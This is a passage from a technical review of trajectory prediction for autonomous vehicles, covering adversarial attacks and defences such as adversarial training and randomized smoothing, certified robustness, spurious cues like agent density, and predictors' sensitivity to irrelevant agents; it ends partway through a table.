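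The trials have clear limits. Lou and colleagues recorded the sensor data on the road and then fed it to the driving software, so the software planned to brake but the car apparently didn't. At 10 km/h a car can stop within about half a metre once it brakes, so an unnecessary stop is much less dangerous than at normal speed. The attackers also knew the detection, tracking and prediction networks. When they made the attack for Trajectron++ and used it on AgentFormer in tests on nuScenes, at most 31% of the predicted paths crossed the car's planned path, compared with up to 63% when they knew the predictor. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, add that attacks aimed at a single moment have only a brief effect, which filtering can remove.

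None of these studies documents an attack on a self-driving car in public traffic. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a car braking for a faked manoeuvre looks much the same from outside as one braking after a sensor error.

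## Which defences against adversarial inputs hold up?

Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, has the best evidence so far. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) used it against an attacker with full access to the defended network. It cut a vehicle predictor's error under attack by 46% while raising its error on ordinary traffic by only 3%. Randomized smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input, reduced errors by up to 90% on recorded roundabout traffic, but that attack was probably not designed to get around the smoothing. Certified versions of smoothing give guarantees that cover every attack below a certain size. The two described here were tested on pedestrians, and their guarantees are too loose to be of much use to a planner.

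### Attackers who know about the defence

A defence can look effective simply because the attack was designed without it in mind. The polynomial smoothing that Saadatnejad and colleagues tried lost about 40% of its benefit against an attack designed to account for it. Defences should therefore be tested against an attacker who knows about them and optimises against them.

How much work it takes to adapt an attack depends on the defence. Adversarial training only changes the network's parameters, so an attack that uses the retrained network's gradients needs no further adaptation. If the defence filters the input first, the attacker also has to compute gradients through the filter, as Zhang and colleagues did with the moving average they applied to vehicle paths. If the defence adds random noise, a change to the input that works for one draw of the noise may fail for the next, so the attacker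 has to average the gradients over many draws, a technique known as expectation over transformation.

Even a well-informed attack shows only that some amount of damage is possible, because a better attack might do more. An empirical defence has survived the attacks people have tried. A guarantee, or certificate, is a proof that no input change below a given size can push the output outside a given range, so it also covers informed attackers. Bahari and colleagues favour guarantees, arguing that heuristic defences have ultimately failed against sufficiently powerful attackers.

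### Adversarial training

Adversarial training has the form

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,Y\big)$$

where $X$ is the observed motion, $Y$ the true future, $\delta$ the attacker's change and $\theta$ the network's parameters. At each training step, the inner problem looks for the change that does the most damage to the current network. The outer problem then adjusts the parameters to reduce the error on the changed input. Because every step includes an attack, training takes several times as much computation as usual.

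The inner problem is harder for predictors that output many futures. Such a network typically draws a random vector $z$ for each future and computes a path from the observed motion and $z$. The attacker has to make even the best of the $K$ paths bad:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \min_{k}\ \lVert f_\theta(X+\delta,\,z_k)-Y\rVert^2$$

The gradient used to compute an attack depends on which random vectors are drawn, and the resulting change to the input can fail when new vectors are drawn. The network then trains on weak attacks and learns to resist only those. Cao and colleagues avoid this by replacing the random vector with its average value while they compute the attack, which gives a single predicted path and a stable gradient.

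A second difficulty is that the attacked inputs change as the network changes, which can make the observed motion too unreliable to learn from. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a generative network trained to complete images of handwritten digits from one quarter of each image. After training with adversarial noise, the network produced much the same digit regardless of the input. If a trajectory predictor stopped using the observed motion in this way, attacks on that motion would have no effect, but the predictions would be useless.

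They therefore add two terms to the loss. One is the ordinary loss on unattacked data, and the other penalizes differences between the network's internal representations of the attacked and unattacked scene. They also enlarge the training set with altered paths, which a vehicle model keeps drivable.

The table shows what each part contributed on a small version of AgentFormer without a map. It gives the average error in metres of the best of five predicted futures on nuScenes. The first column covers the networks trained against half-metre shifts.

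| Training | No attack | Shifts up to 0.5 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 6.86 | 11.53 |
| Simple adversarial training | 2.75 | 5.44 | 9.20 |
| With the stable attack | 2.61 | 3.88 | 4.35 |
| Plus the penalty on summaries | 2.29 | 3.76 | 4.28 |
| Plus the ordinary loss | 2.23 | 3.71 | 3.83 |
| Plus the extra paths | 2.14 | 3.69 | 3.82 |

Nearly all the added robustness comes from the better attack during training. The other parts mostly win back accuracy on ordinary traffic.

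In the main result, the defence cut the full AgentFormer's error under attacks with half-metre shifts from 5.09 to 2.73 metres, and raised its error without an attack from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. Simple adversarial training cut the error under attack to 3.81 metres and raised the error without an attack by 35%.

The 46% reduction depends on using an attack that can move each position freely within the limit. When Cao and colleagues used the older attack by Zhang and colleagues, which also limits speed and acceleration, the defence reduced the error by only 18%, from 2.62 metres to 2.14. The defence removes a similar share of the error that each attack adds, 75% for the free attack and 70% for the limited one, but the limited attack adds less error.

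This result comes from a test against an informed attacker, which used gradients from the defended network. The attack ran for 20 steps, and Cao and colleagues found that further steps did little more damage. However, the training and test attacks are closely related, and a different kind of attack might do more damage. When the limit doubled, the defended network's error rose only from 2.73 to 2.86 metres, whereas the undefended network's rose from 5.09 to 8.57 metres. Training against the larger shifts may have worked well, but the same pattern would appear if the attack got stuck before finding the most damaging shifts.

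Under attacks with shifts of up to 1 metre, the defended network still missed the true path in 51% of cases. The undefended network missed it in 88% of cases under attack and 29% without an attack. In simulations with a planner, attacks on the undefended network led to ten collisions, and the defended network avoided all ten. Ten cases are too few to establish a low failure rate, because a network that failed in 25% of such scenes would still have about a 6% chance of avoiding all ten collisions.

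### Protection against other kinds of attack

Zhang and colleagues had decided against adversarial training partly because it might protect only against the type of attack used in training. Jiao, Liu and colleagues tested this concern on vehicles in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*. They used three attacks that could each shift positions by up to 1 metre. One aimed for a large average error, one for a sideways error and one for an error along the road.

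Their method also adds a stage to the network that splits its summary of the scene into three parts: a single number for the time gap to the car in front, a choice between going straight on, moving left and moving right, and everything else. When the gap or the manoeuvre is clear in a recording, training adds a penalty for getting it wrong under attack to the usual penalty for a wrong path. The added penalty carries more weight if the attack flips the predicted manoeuvre. The aim is to protect the basic manoeuvre before the exact positions.

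The table gives average errors in metres under the first attack, with the error without an attack in brackets.

| Training | Argoverse 1 | Argoverse 2 | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.17 (1.43) | 4.52 (0.79) | 3.93 (1.78) |
| Standard adversarial training | 3.79 (1.67) | 3.67 (1.06) | 3.68 (1.87) |
| Jiao and colleagues | 3.51 (1.75) | 2.67 (1.20) | 2.90 (1.87) |

Jiao and colleagues report that adversarial training reduces prediction error by 32% to 73% across all attacks, although the Apolloscape column in their results works out at 26%. The largest reduction is in sideways error on Apolloscape, from 1.54 to 0.41 metres. The training also increases error on ordinary traffic, by 5% on Apolloscape and up to 52% on Argoverse 2, so the 3% increase that Cao and colleagues achieved is not typical of adversarial training. Mixing attacked and ordinary scenes during training reduced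 the increase on Argoverse 2 to 35%, but the error under attack rose to 3.33 metres.

The protection partly carried over to other attacks. After training only on sideways attacks, the method reduced errors along the road by 33%, compared with 16% for standard adversarial training. But the three attacks differ only in their aim and use the same optimisation and the same limit, so this is a fairly mild test of how the defence would cope with an unfamiliar attack. Jiao and colleagues assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the target system, which nominally meets the standard.

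Adding random changes to the training paths lowered the error under attack on Argoverse 1 only to 4.62 metres. This agrees with the pedestrian result that training with random noise helps little against optimised changes.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can be added to an existing predictor without retraining it. It has four steps:

1. Add random noise to the observed motion, usually from a bell-shaped distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$.
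2. Run the predictor on the noisy copy.
3. Repeat this $N$ times with fresh noise.
4. Combine the $N$ predictions, for example by averaging them.

The smoothed predictor $g$ built from an original predictor $f$ is

$$g(X)=\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[f(X+\varepsilon)\big]\;\approx\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(X+\varepsilon_i),\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose a network predicts a lane change, 3.5 metres to the side, whenever a car has drifted by more than 10 centimetres, and otherwise predicts that it will go straight. If a car has drifted by 8 centimetres and an attacker adds 5, the prediction jumps by 3.5 metres. Now suppose the defence averages the predictions for many copies of the input, each with random noise of 25 centimetres added. The share of copies that cross the threshold rises from 47% before the attack to 55% after it, so the average prediction moves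 only from 1.64 to 1.92 metres. The defence removes most of the attack's effect, but both averages lie near the lane marking, where the car is unlikely to end up.

Averaging predictions over noisy inputs doesn't help if the predictor simply extends the last observed velocity, because the noise cancels out and the smoothed prediction matches the original. Smoothing can only weaken attacks that exploit abrupt changes in the network's output, so it would not undo any damage caused by extrapolation.

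In 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested the method on two vehicle predictors, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, with $N$ = 20. They reused the simulator left turns and German roundabouts from their attack studies, and allowed only changes that kept the paths drivable. They added noise either to the positions or to the acceleration and steering, from which a vehicle model then computed the noisy path. The table shows average errors in metres for noise equivalent to 25 centimetres, using the type of noise that suited each network.

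| Network and data | Smoothing | No attack | Shifts up to 0.25 m | Shifts up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, left turns | None | 0.47 | 0.66 | 2.06 |
| | Positions | 0.47 | 0.64 | 2.02 |
| Trajectron++, roundabouts | None | 0.12 | 4.99 | 6.34 |
| | Positions | 0.34 | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| ADAPT, left turns | None | 1.17 | 1.87 | 2.95 |
| | Acceleration and steering | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.43 |
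| ADAPT, roundabouts | None | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| | Acceleration and steering | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

The error under attack fell in every case, by 1% to 72%. The best result came from combining smoothing with training Trajectron++ on roundabout data with noise added to acceleration and steering. This cut the error for quarter-metre shifts by 90%, to 0.49 metres. For ADAPT, adding the same training gave worse results than smoothing alone.

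Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing reduces accuracy on ordinary traffic only marginally, if at all. That holds for three of the four pairs in the table. On the roundabouts, Trajectron++'s error on ordinary traffic roughly tripled, though it rose by only 22 centimetres. The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the smoothing settings. With 1 metre of noise on the positions, ADAPT's error on ordinary left turns rose from 1.17 to 6.58 metres. Developers would have to find suitable settings for each network, and possibly for each type of road.

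The method runs the network 20 times for each prediction, though it can do so in parallel. Training with noise takes about as much computation as ordinary training, because it uses only one noisy copy of each example at a time.

Schumann and colleagues describe a white-box attack but do not say that it took the smoothing into account, and some results suggest that it didn't. For ADAPT on left turns, the smoothed error fell from 1.56 to 1.43 metres when the limit on changes to the path rose from 0.5 to 1 metre. An attacker with a higher limit can always reuse the smaller change, so raising the limit should not reduce the damage from an effective attack on the smoothed predictor. With 1 metre of noise on the positions, the largest attack reduced the error from 6.58 to 5.72 metres, so the attacker would have done better to leave the path unchanged. The attacks were probably optimised against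 the original network, in which case the measured gains from smoothing are an upper estimate. Repeating the experiment with gradients averaged over the noise would show how much of the gain remains.

The choice of network can matter as much as the defence. On the roundabouts, unsmoothed ADAPT had an error of 0.75 metres under the 1-metre attack, compared with 0.93 metres for the best smoothed version of Trajectron++. Without an attack, however, ADAPT's error on the roundabouts is more than four times that of Trajectron++. In *STEP*, Schumann and colleagues also found ADAPT more robust under distribution shift and suggested that its architecture was the reason, but they did not identify which part.

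### From averages to guarantees

Smoothing can also provide a guarantee. In *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, Bahari and colleagues put a box around each predicted position of a pedestrian and bound how far any small change in the observed path can move the smoothed prediction. They take the median of the noisy predictions, separately for each coordinate. For every change $\delta$ with $\lVert\delta\rVert\le R$, the smoothed coordinate satisfies

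$$q_{\Phi(-R/\sigma)}(X)\ \le\ g(X+\delta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(R/\sigma)}(X)$$

where $q_p$ is the value below which a share $p$ of the noisy predictions fall, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If $R$ is half of $\sigma$, the box runs from the 31st to the 69th percentile. The reason is that the attacker can only shift the whole cloud of noisy inputs by $R$, and such a shift changes the probability of any outcome by a limited amount. A prediction that becomes the median after the attack must have been between those percentiles before it.

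More noise brings the percentiles closer together, which usually shrinks the box, but it blurs the input and makes the prediction less accurate. Bahari and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy with a denoiser, a small network trained to remove random noise from paths. For the same accuracy, the denoiser cut the distance from the centre to the corner of the final box from 1.20 to 0.78 metres. Using the mean instead of the median made the boxes considerably larger.

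The guarantee covers perturbations of up to $R$ = 0.1 metres, measured over the whole observed path. It therefore holds if an attacker moves one position by 10 centimetres or all nine by 3.3 centimetres each. This limit is about the size of the smallest pedestrian attacks by Saadatnejad and colleagues, and far below the 20 centimetres to 1 metre common in vehicle studies.

| Predictor | Final error | Final error, smoothed | Guaranteed worst final error | Collision rate, smoothed | Possible collisions |
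|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| Social force | 1.25 m | 1.26 m | 2.27 m | 8.0% | 46% |

Accuracy falls by only 1% to 8%, but the guarantee is loose. The last column gives the share of cases in which the guarantee cannot rule out a collision because another pedestrian's real path enters one of the boxes. A planner that avoided every box would be blocked far more often than one that used the predictions alone.

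The social-force model has the highest guaranteed error, which supports the suspicion that it is less robust than it appeared under the transferred attacks of Saadatnejad and colleagues.

In a separate comparison on part of the data, Bahari and colleagues attacked the original EqMotion with the same limit and raised its final error from 1.12 to 1.73 metres. For the smoothed version, the guaranteed worst case under any attack within that limit was 1.87 metres. The original's error stayed below that figure in this test, but a better attack could push it higher.

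The guarantee is also weaker in practice than in the proof. The proof uses exact percentiles over infinitely many noisy copies, but Bahari and colleagues estimate them from 100. If 60% of all possible predictions lie below some value, the share in a sample of 100 will often be 55% or 65%. Their algorithm takes the limits of the box directly from the sample and adds no margin for this error. More samples would reduce the error but take longer to compute. With 100, the time for a prediction on a graphics card rose from 0.07 to 0.10 seconds.

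The results above also assume that only one person's path changes. If every path in the scene can change, as with ordinary sensor errors, the distance from the centre of the final box to its corner grows from 0.99 to 1.21 metres. Letting EqMotion predict twenty futures reduces this distance to 0.64 metres, because each future can represent a single type of behaviour.

### Certifying that an error stays acceptable

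Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something different, also for pedestrians. They set a maximum acceptable error $s$ and count how often the predictions for noisy copies stay within it. If the true share is at least $p$, and $p$ is above one half, then for all changes up to

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

at least half of the noisy predictions remain acceptable. For example, with noise of 0.4 metres and a share of 99%, $R$ is 0.93 metres. The method estimates $p$ from 10,000 noisy copies and, unlike Bahari and colleagues' algorithm, subtracts a margin for sampling error.

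One version of the test requires only the best of twenty predicted futures to be acceptable, and the other requires all futures to be. In the first version, with $s$ = 2 metres on ETH-UCY, the share of cases certified as safe was larger than the share in which undefended networks remained safe under an actual attack. This held for input changes up to the largest the method can certify. The effect on accuracy depends on the network. With noise of 1 metre, MemoNet's average error rose from 0.21 to 0.59 metres, while that of Trajectron++ fell from 0.29 to 0.26 metres. The drop in Trajectron++'s error probably comes from the way the method groups thousands of predictions into twenty representative ones.

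The limit of 2 metres is lenient, since the undefended networks are off by less than 0.3 metres on average. The second version needs even larger limits for networks that predict diverse futures. For one pedestrian, the method could not certify AgentFormer with a limit of 2 metres, but it certified the network against input changes of up to 0.25 metres with a limit of 3 metres, and up to 0.70 metres with a limit of 5 metres. Someone who walks at 1.3 metres per second is on average 3.4 metres from the starting point over the 4.8-second forecast, so a limit of 4 metres would accept a prediction that this person will stand still.

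A car could not compute this certificate while driving, because checking whether a prediction is acceptable requires the person's true future path. Developers can instead use Zhang, Jin and colleagues' method to compare predictors on recorded data. The boxes of Bahari and colleagues require only the observed motion, so a planner could use them on the road if they were tight enough.

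## Why would a predictor use the number of agents as a cue?

Crowded places tend to have more curved paths, so a network can learn to predict a turn whenever many agents are around, even on a straight street. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (Liu, Cadei and colleagues, 2021) used agent density to illustrate this error and proposed a training penalty against it. Its controlled experiment, however, varied an artificial noise reading on pedestrian data rather than density. When the noise was eight times the highest strength used in training, the average error of an ordinarily trained network rose to about 3.0 metres, roughly three times its normal level. Networks trained with the penalty were much less affected.

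### How a useless feature becomes a cue

Training favours any feature that reduces the error on the recordings, even if that feature has no influence on how people move. In a well-known demonstration from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), a network had to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and in the training images each group usually had its own colour. After ordinary training, the network relied mainly on colour. It was very accurate on the training images but worse than chance on test images, where the colours were usually swapped.

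A predictor can learn to use the number of agents as a cue when that number correlates with how cars move in the training data. Suppose the recordings come from two places. One is a busy junction with about 20 agents in view, where most cars turn. The other is a quiet, straight street with about 4 agents, where cars drive straight on. The rules "predict a turn if there are more than 12 agents" and "predict a turn if the lane leads into one" both work well on these recordings, so nothing in the data favours the second rule.

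Now the self-driving car enters a straight street at rush hour, again with 20 agents in view, most of them parked or queuing. The counting rule predicts a turn. If a car drives straight on at 5 metres per second and the predicted turn has a radius of 10 metres, the prediction is off by 11.5 metres after about three seconds. The rule also fails at a quiet junction, where it predicts that turning cars will go straight on.

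Pedestrian predictors may be more prone than vehicle predictors to using the number of agents as a cue. On ETH-UCY they usually get no map, so the number of people may be one of the few hints about the surroundings. A vehicle predictor can get the layout from its map, but it can still learn other shortcuts. *CausalVAD* (2026), a paper on end-to-end driving, gives the example of training data in which agents brake mostly at intersections. The network may then learn to associate intersections with slowing down.

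### Is density really irrelevant?

In some recordings, pedestrians' paths curve more as density rises, but density is an unreliable cue because high density can go with curved paths in one place and straight paths in another. *OpenTraj* (Amirian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) measured how direct each pedestrian's path was by dividing the straight-line distance between its start and end by its length. In controlled experiments with crowds at bottlenecks, paths became less direct as density rose. Elsewhere, complicated paths came from the layout of the scene. *OpenTraj* also points out that a dense crowd can be easier to predict if everyone flows the same way.

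Most ETH-UCY paths are fairly straight, so knowing the number of people can't help much in predicting them. The range of densities is also narrow. *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities* (Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux, 2023) gives averages from 0.13 people per square metre at the Hotel site to 0.38 at the University site, compared with up to 3.0 in laboratory corridors.

Korbmacher and colleagues also stress that density affects how people behave, so it isn't a purely spurious feature. But most of the useful information is in the neighbours' positions and movements, which the network already receives. The network should react to someone about to cross the target's path, and hardly at all to thirty people on the far side of a square.

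### Laws, styles and spurious features

Liu and colleagues divide the hidden factors behind recorded motion into three groups:

- Invariant laws hold for everyone everywhere, such as inertia.
- Motion styles also influence how people move but differ between places. Examples are keeping left or right and the distance people leave between each other.
- Spurious features include, in the paper's examples, sensor noise and agent density.

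A predictor that has learned the wrong style should still output plausible, though inaccurate, paths. Liu and colleagues expect much larger errors from one that relies on a spurious feature, because the correlation can change completely in a new place.

In the paper's causal diagram, density and curvature have a common cause, the surroundings, and neither affects the other. According to the appendix, people in a crowd block the sensor's view of each other, which makes observations noisier, but they also interact, which bends their paths. On this account, crowding does cause some of the curvature, so noise is the clearer example of a spurious feature.

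### A penalty for cues that change between places

Researchers usually merge recordings from different places into one training set. Liu and colleagues argue that this destroys information about which correlations are stable. They keep the places separate and minimise

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e\in E}\Big[R^e(\phi,g)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_g R^e(\phi,g)\rVert^2\Big]$$

where $E$ is the set of training places, $\phi$ the encoder, $g$ the decoder and $R^e$ the average prediction error in place $e$. The gradient $\nabla_g R^e$ measures how much the error in that place would change if the decoder changed slightly. It is zero if the decoder already suits that place. The penalty therefore punishes a decoder that is a compromise between places, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

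Suppose the decoder has a single parameter $w$ and predicts that a person will move $w$ metres sideways for every ten people in view. In scenes with ten people, the person actually moves 3 metres in place A and 1 metre in place B. Ordinary training on squared error gives $w = 2$, where the two gradients, $2(w-3) = -2$ and $2(w-1) = 2$, cancel out. The penalty squares each gradient before averaging, so they no longer cancel and the average is 4. If the encoder passes on a feature that has the same relationship to sideways motion in both places, such as a bend in the footpath, one value of $w$ can fit both places and the penalty drops to zero.

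The penalty can't detect a spurious feature that behaves the same way in every training place. If ten people coincided with 2 metres of sideways motion in both A and B, both gradients would be zero. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) argues that comparing environments cannot expose a false link in a driving planner if the link holds in all of them. In the earlier example, the counting rule works at both the junction and the quiet street, so the penalty would do little to discourage it. To expose the rule, the training data would also have to include a crowded straight street or a quiet junction.

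Invariant risk minimization also has theoretical problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) constructs predictors that use environment-specific features and still have a small penalty. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) finds that the practical form of the penalty fails on some variants of the coloured-digit task.

Researchers still use the penalty but claim less for it. *CARE* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to predicting whether road users such as pedestrians and cyclists will go straight, turn or stop, with training data grouped by rainfall and time of day. The paper states that a low penalty does not establish invariance. In its tests, the largest single gain in accuracy under unfamiliar conditions came from another part of the method, which trains the network to reconstruct hidden parts of the observed path.

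### The noise experiment

For the controlled test, Liu and colleagues added a third input to the two coordinates of each pedestrian in ETH-UCY. It stands for the level of observation noise:

$$\gamma_t = \lVert v_{t+8}-v_t\rVert^2,\qquad \sigma_t=\alpha\,(\gamma_t+1)$$

Here $v_t$ is the distance and direction moved in one time step, $\gamma_t$ measures how much the path curves or changes speed, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the artificial cue. The positions stay the same. The training data came from four places, with strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. The test used the fifth, ETH, with strengths from 1 to 64. All networks were versions of STGAT, which uses attention to combine the motion of neighbouring pedestrians, and each predicted a single path per person.

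All the methods did well at strengths up to 8. At 64, the average error reached about 3.0 metres with ordinary training and about 2.5 metres with an earlier method that estimates the bias in the data and subtracts it. In one illustrated example, these two methods predicted paths that slowed abruptly as the strength rose, although the person's observed motion was identical. The network trained with the penalty predicted almost the same path throughout.

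Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with the public code and reported exact figures in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting*. The table gives average displacement errors in metres.

| Training | Strength 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Bias subtraction | 0.80 | 1.62 | 2.32 | 2.68 |
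| Penalty, λ = 1 | 0.94 | 1.04 | 1.52 | 1.96 |
| Penalty, λ = 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.56 |

The penalty clearly helps, but between strengths 8 and 64 the error still rises by 40% with the best weight and more than doubles with the lowest. The penalty also reduces accuracy by 14% to 23% at strength 8, which is within the training range. Liu and colleagues found that a larger weight made the network more robust. In the repeat this is true up to strength 32, but at 64 a weight of 3 does better than 5.

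The sharp rise at strength 16 fits how the reading works. Someone who walks straight ahead at a steady speed has $\gamma_t = 0$, so their reading equals the strength, $\alpha$. At strength 8, a reading of 16 means that the person's velocity changes by 2.5 metres per second, about enough for a walker to turn round. At strength 16, everyone who walks straight ahead at a steady speed has a reading of 16. A network that has learned to rely on the reading would predict that they will slow down or turn back.

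The artificial cue is probably also much stronger than density could be. According to its formula, each reading compares the current velocity with the velocity eight steps later. The network observes only eight steps, so the later velocity is part of what it has to predict. The number of people in view doesn't provide such specific information about future motion.

Developers can leave out a separate input if they know it is unreliable. Agent density is harder to remove because any network that receives the neighbours' paths also receives information about how many neighbours there are.

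Liu and colleagues also tested the penalty on the original data, without the artificial input. They trained on four places and tested on Hotel, where the penalty reduced the average error by 15%, from 0.54 to 0.46 metres. The places differ in many ways, and the result doesn't show which difference mattered. Density is an unlikely explanation, since Hotel is about as crowded as ETH, one of the training places.

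### Why the penalty fails on motion styles

The penalty made no difference when the motion style changed. Liu and colleagues simulated pedestrians who cross a circle while keeping a minimum distance from each other, which was 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres in training. The table gives average errors in metres.

| Training | Training distances | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.309 |
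| Penalty | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.309 |
| Separate style encoder | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.242 |
| Style encoder and penalty | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.221 |

To predict people's paths, a network needs information about how much distance they keep, but this distance differs between the training sets. The penalty discourages features whose relationship to future motion varies, so it tends to remove this information along with the spurious features. The separate encoder recovers it from longer example recordings of the same style. Even with this encoder, the error at 0.8 metres is more than three times the error on the training distances.

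When a few examples of the new style were available, Liu and colleagues could retrain only the small part of the network that applies the style. With two batches of 64 examples, this worked as well as retraining the whole network with five batches. According to a survey of motion prediction by Wang and colleagues, a later method called CILF also tries to keep useful local features, by splitting the features that vary between places into a useful part and a spurious part and using only the useful part for prediction.

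Crowding may affect people differently in different places. If so, density would act partly like a motion style, and a penalty that stopped the predictor from using density at all would also remove useful information.

### From noise to density

Later papers often cite Liu and colleagues on density. *C²INet* (2024), for example, accurately credits them with highlighting a correlation between future paths and agent density. Rahimi and colleagues cite the Liu paper, under its 2022 conference date, for the density failure in their list. But none of the experiments in that paper isolates density or involves cars.

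It isn't clear that the pedestrian networks of that time made much use of density. In the tests where Makansi et al. found that only the target's own past mattered, a random made-up neighbour contributed about as much as a real one. The direct evidence comes from vehicle studies. *Causal Agents* (Roelofs, Sun and colleagues, 2022) deleted agents that had no influence on the driver, and Navarro and colleagues kept the scenes with the most such agents out of training. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) found that many surrounding agents make recent predictors less accurate.

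A predictor can also react to the number of agents without having learned it as a cue. Attention weights add up to one, so each additional agent takes some weight from the others. Suppose the one relevant neighbour has an attention score of 3 and every irrelevant agent scores 0. The relevant neighbour gets 83% of the weight when there are 4 irrelevant agents, but only 25% when there are 60. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that attention must spread out in this way when the scores stay within fixed limits and the number of items keeps growing. The result is general, and the paper does not test it on driving.

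The two explanations call for different remedies. More varied training data or an invariance penalty could stop a network from learning density as a cue, but neither would stop attention from spreading across many agents. That might require limiting how many agents the network attends to. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by training a predictor on data in which paths are equally curved in crowded and quiet scenes. Density would then be of little use for predicting curvature, so any remaining sensitivity to irrelevant agents would more likely come from the attention mechanism.

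## Do predictors react to agents that do not matter?

Predictors do react to agents that do not matter, though the average loss of accuracy is small. Roelofs and colleagues took recorded Waymo scenes and deleted every agent that human labellers considered irrelevant to the recording car's driving. This changed the error in a scene by an average of 25% to 38% of the model's normal error. The error fell nearly as often as it rose, so the mean error increased by only 2% to 8%. Rahimi and colleagues object that some of the deleted agents probably did matter, and they argue that predictors' main fault is to underestimate the agents that influence the one being predicted. Jost and colleagues report that many neighbouring agents make predictions worse. That effect is large for two networks on nuScenes and close to zero for two on Waymo.

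### Deleting the agents that labellers ruled out

Roelofs and colleagues wanted a test in which the input changes but the correct forecast stays the same. They call an agent non-causal if a driver would follow the same path without it. A robust predictor should output the same forecast when such an agent is removed.

Labellers watched 20-second recordings from the Waymo validation data and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would affect a human driver. Five people labelled each recording. They had instructions to include an agent when in doubt, and one vote was enough to count it as causal. About a quarter of the causal agents got only one vote. This procedure errs towards keeping agents, which makes it less likely that a deleted one mattered.

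On average, the labellers marked 13% of the agents in a scene as causal. Causal agents were 28 metres from the recording car on average, compared with 49 metres for all agents. Cyclists were more likely to be causal than cars or pedestrians, presumably because many of the cars are parked and many of the pedestrians are on pavements.

The labels cover only influences on the recording car, because the cameras and laser scanner show the scene from its position. The test therefore uses predictions of that car's path. A self-driving car mainly needs forecasts of other vehicles, whose surroundings it sees less well, and those forecasts could be more or less sensitive.

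The table shows how prediction error changed when Roelofs and colleagues deleted all non-causal agents. The error is minADE with six modes, in metres, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds.

| Network | Trained to predict | Error before | Error after | Rise in mean error | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Recording car | 0.376 | 0.395 | 5% | 0.141 (38%) |
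| SceneTransformer | Recording car | 0.250 | 0.265 | 6% | 0.067 (27%) |
| Wayformer | Recording car | 0.393 | 0.406 | 3% | 0.101 (26%) |
| MultiPath++ | All agents | 0.900 | 0.945 | 5% | 0.226 (25%) |
| SceneTransformer, marginal | All agents | 0.305 | 0.328 | 8% | 0.081 (27%) |
| SceneTransformer, joint | All agents | 0.493 | 0.504 | 2% | 0.170 (34%) |

Joint prediction, one of the remedies for colliding paths, might make predictors more sensitive to agents that do not matter. The joint SceneTransformer reacted more strongly to such agents than the marginal one, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest that joint training makes a network attend more to all agents. But the joint version also had the smallest rise in mean error, so the evidence is mixed.

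Deleting the non-causal agents had little effect on predicted collisions. Overlap rates, which ranged from 17% to 21% before the deletion, changed by −0.1 to +1.1 percentage points.

### Why the two figures differ

The last column of the table comes from

$$\text{Abs}(\Delta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert e'_i-e_i\rvert$$

where $e_i$ is the error in scene $i$ before the deletion, $e'_i$ the error afterwards and $n$ the number of scenes. If one scene goes from 0.30 to 0.44 metres and another from 0.45 to 0.31, the mean error stays the same, but the average absolute change is 0.14 metres.

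This is close to what happened with MultiPath++. Deleting the agents raised its mean error by only 1.9 centimetres, but the error in each scene changed by an average of 14.1 centimetres in one direction or the other. Averaged over all scenes, these figures imply increases of 8.0 centimetres and decreases of 6.1. Since 43% of scenes improved, the average improvement and the average deterioration were both about 14 centimetres.

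The mean is the better guide to how much the deletion reduces accuracy. The absolute change shows how much the network's output depends on agents it should ignore, so it counts improvements as failures too. Neither figure shows how the changes vary between scenes. The error moved by 10 centimetres or less in most scenes, but by more than a metre in a few and by up to 8 metres in the worst.

Roelofs and colleagues also deleted other groups of agents, including a random selection of non-causal agents equal in number to the causal ones.

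| Deleted agents | Average absolute change, all six networks | Mean error, MultiPath++ | Scenes that improved, MultiPath++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.376 m | – |
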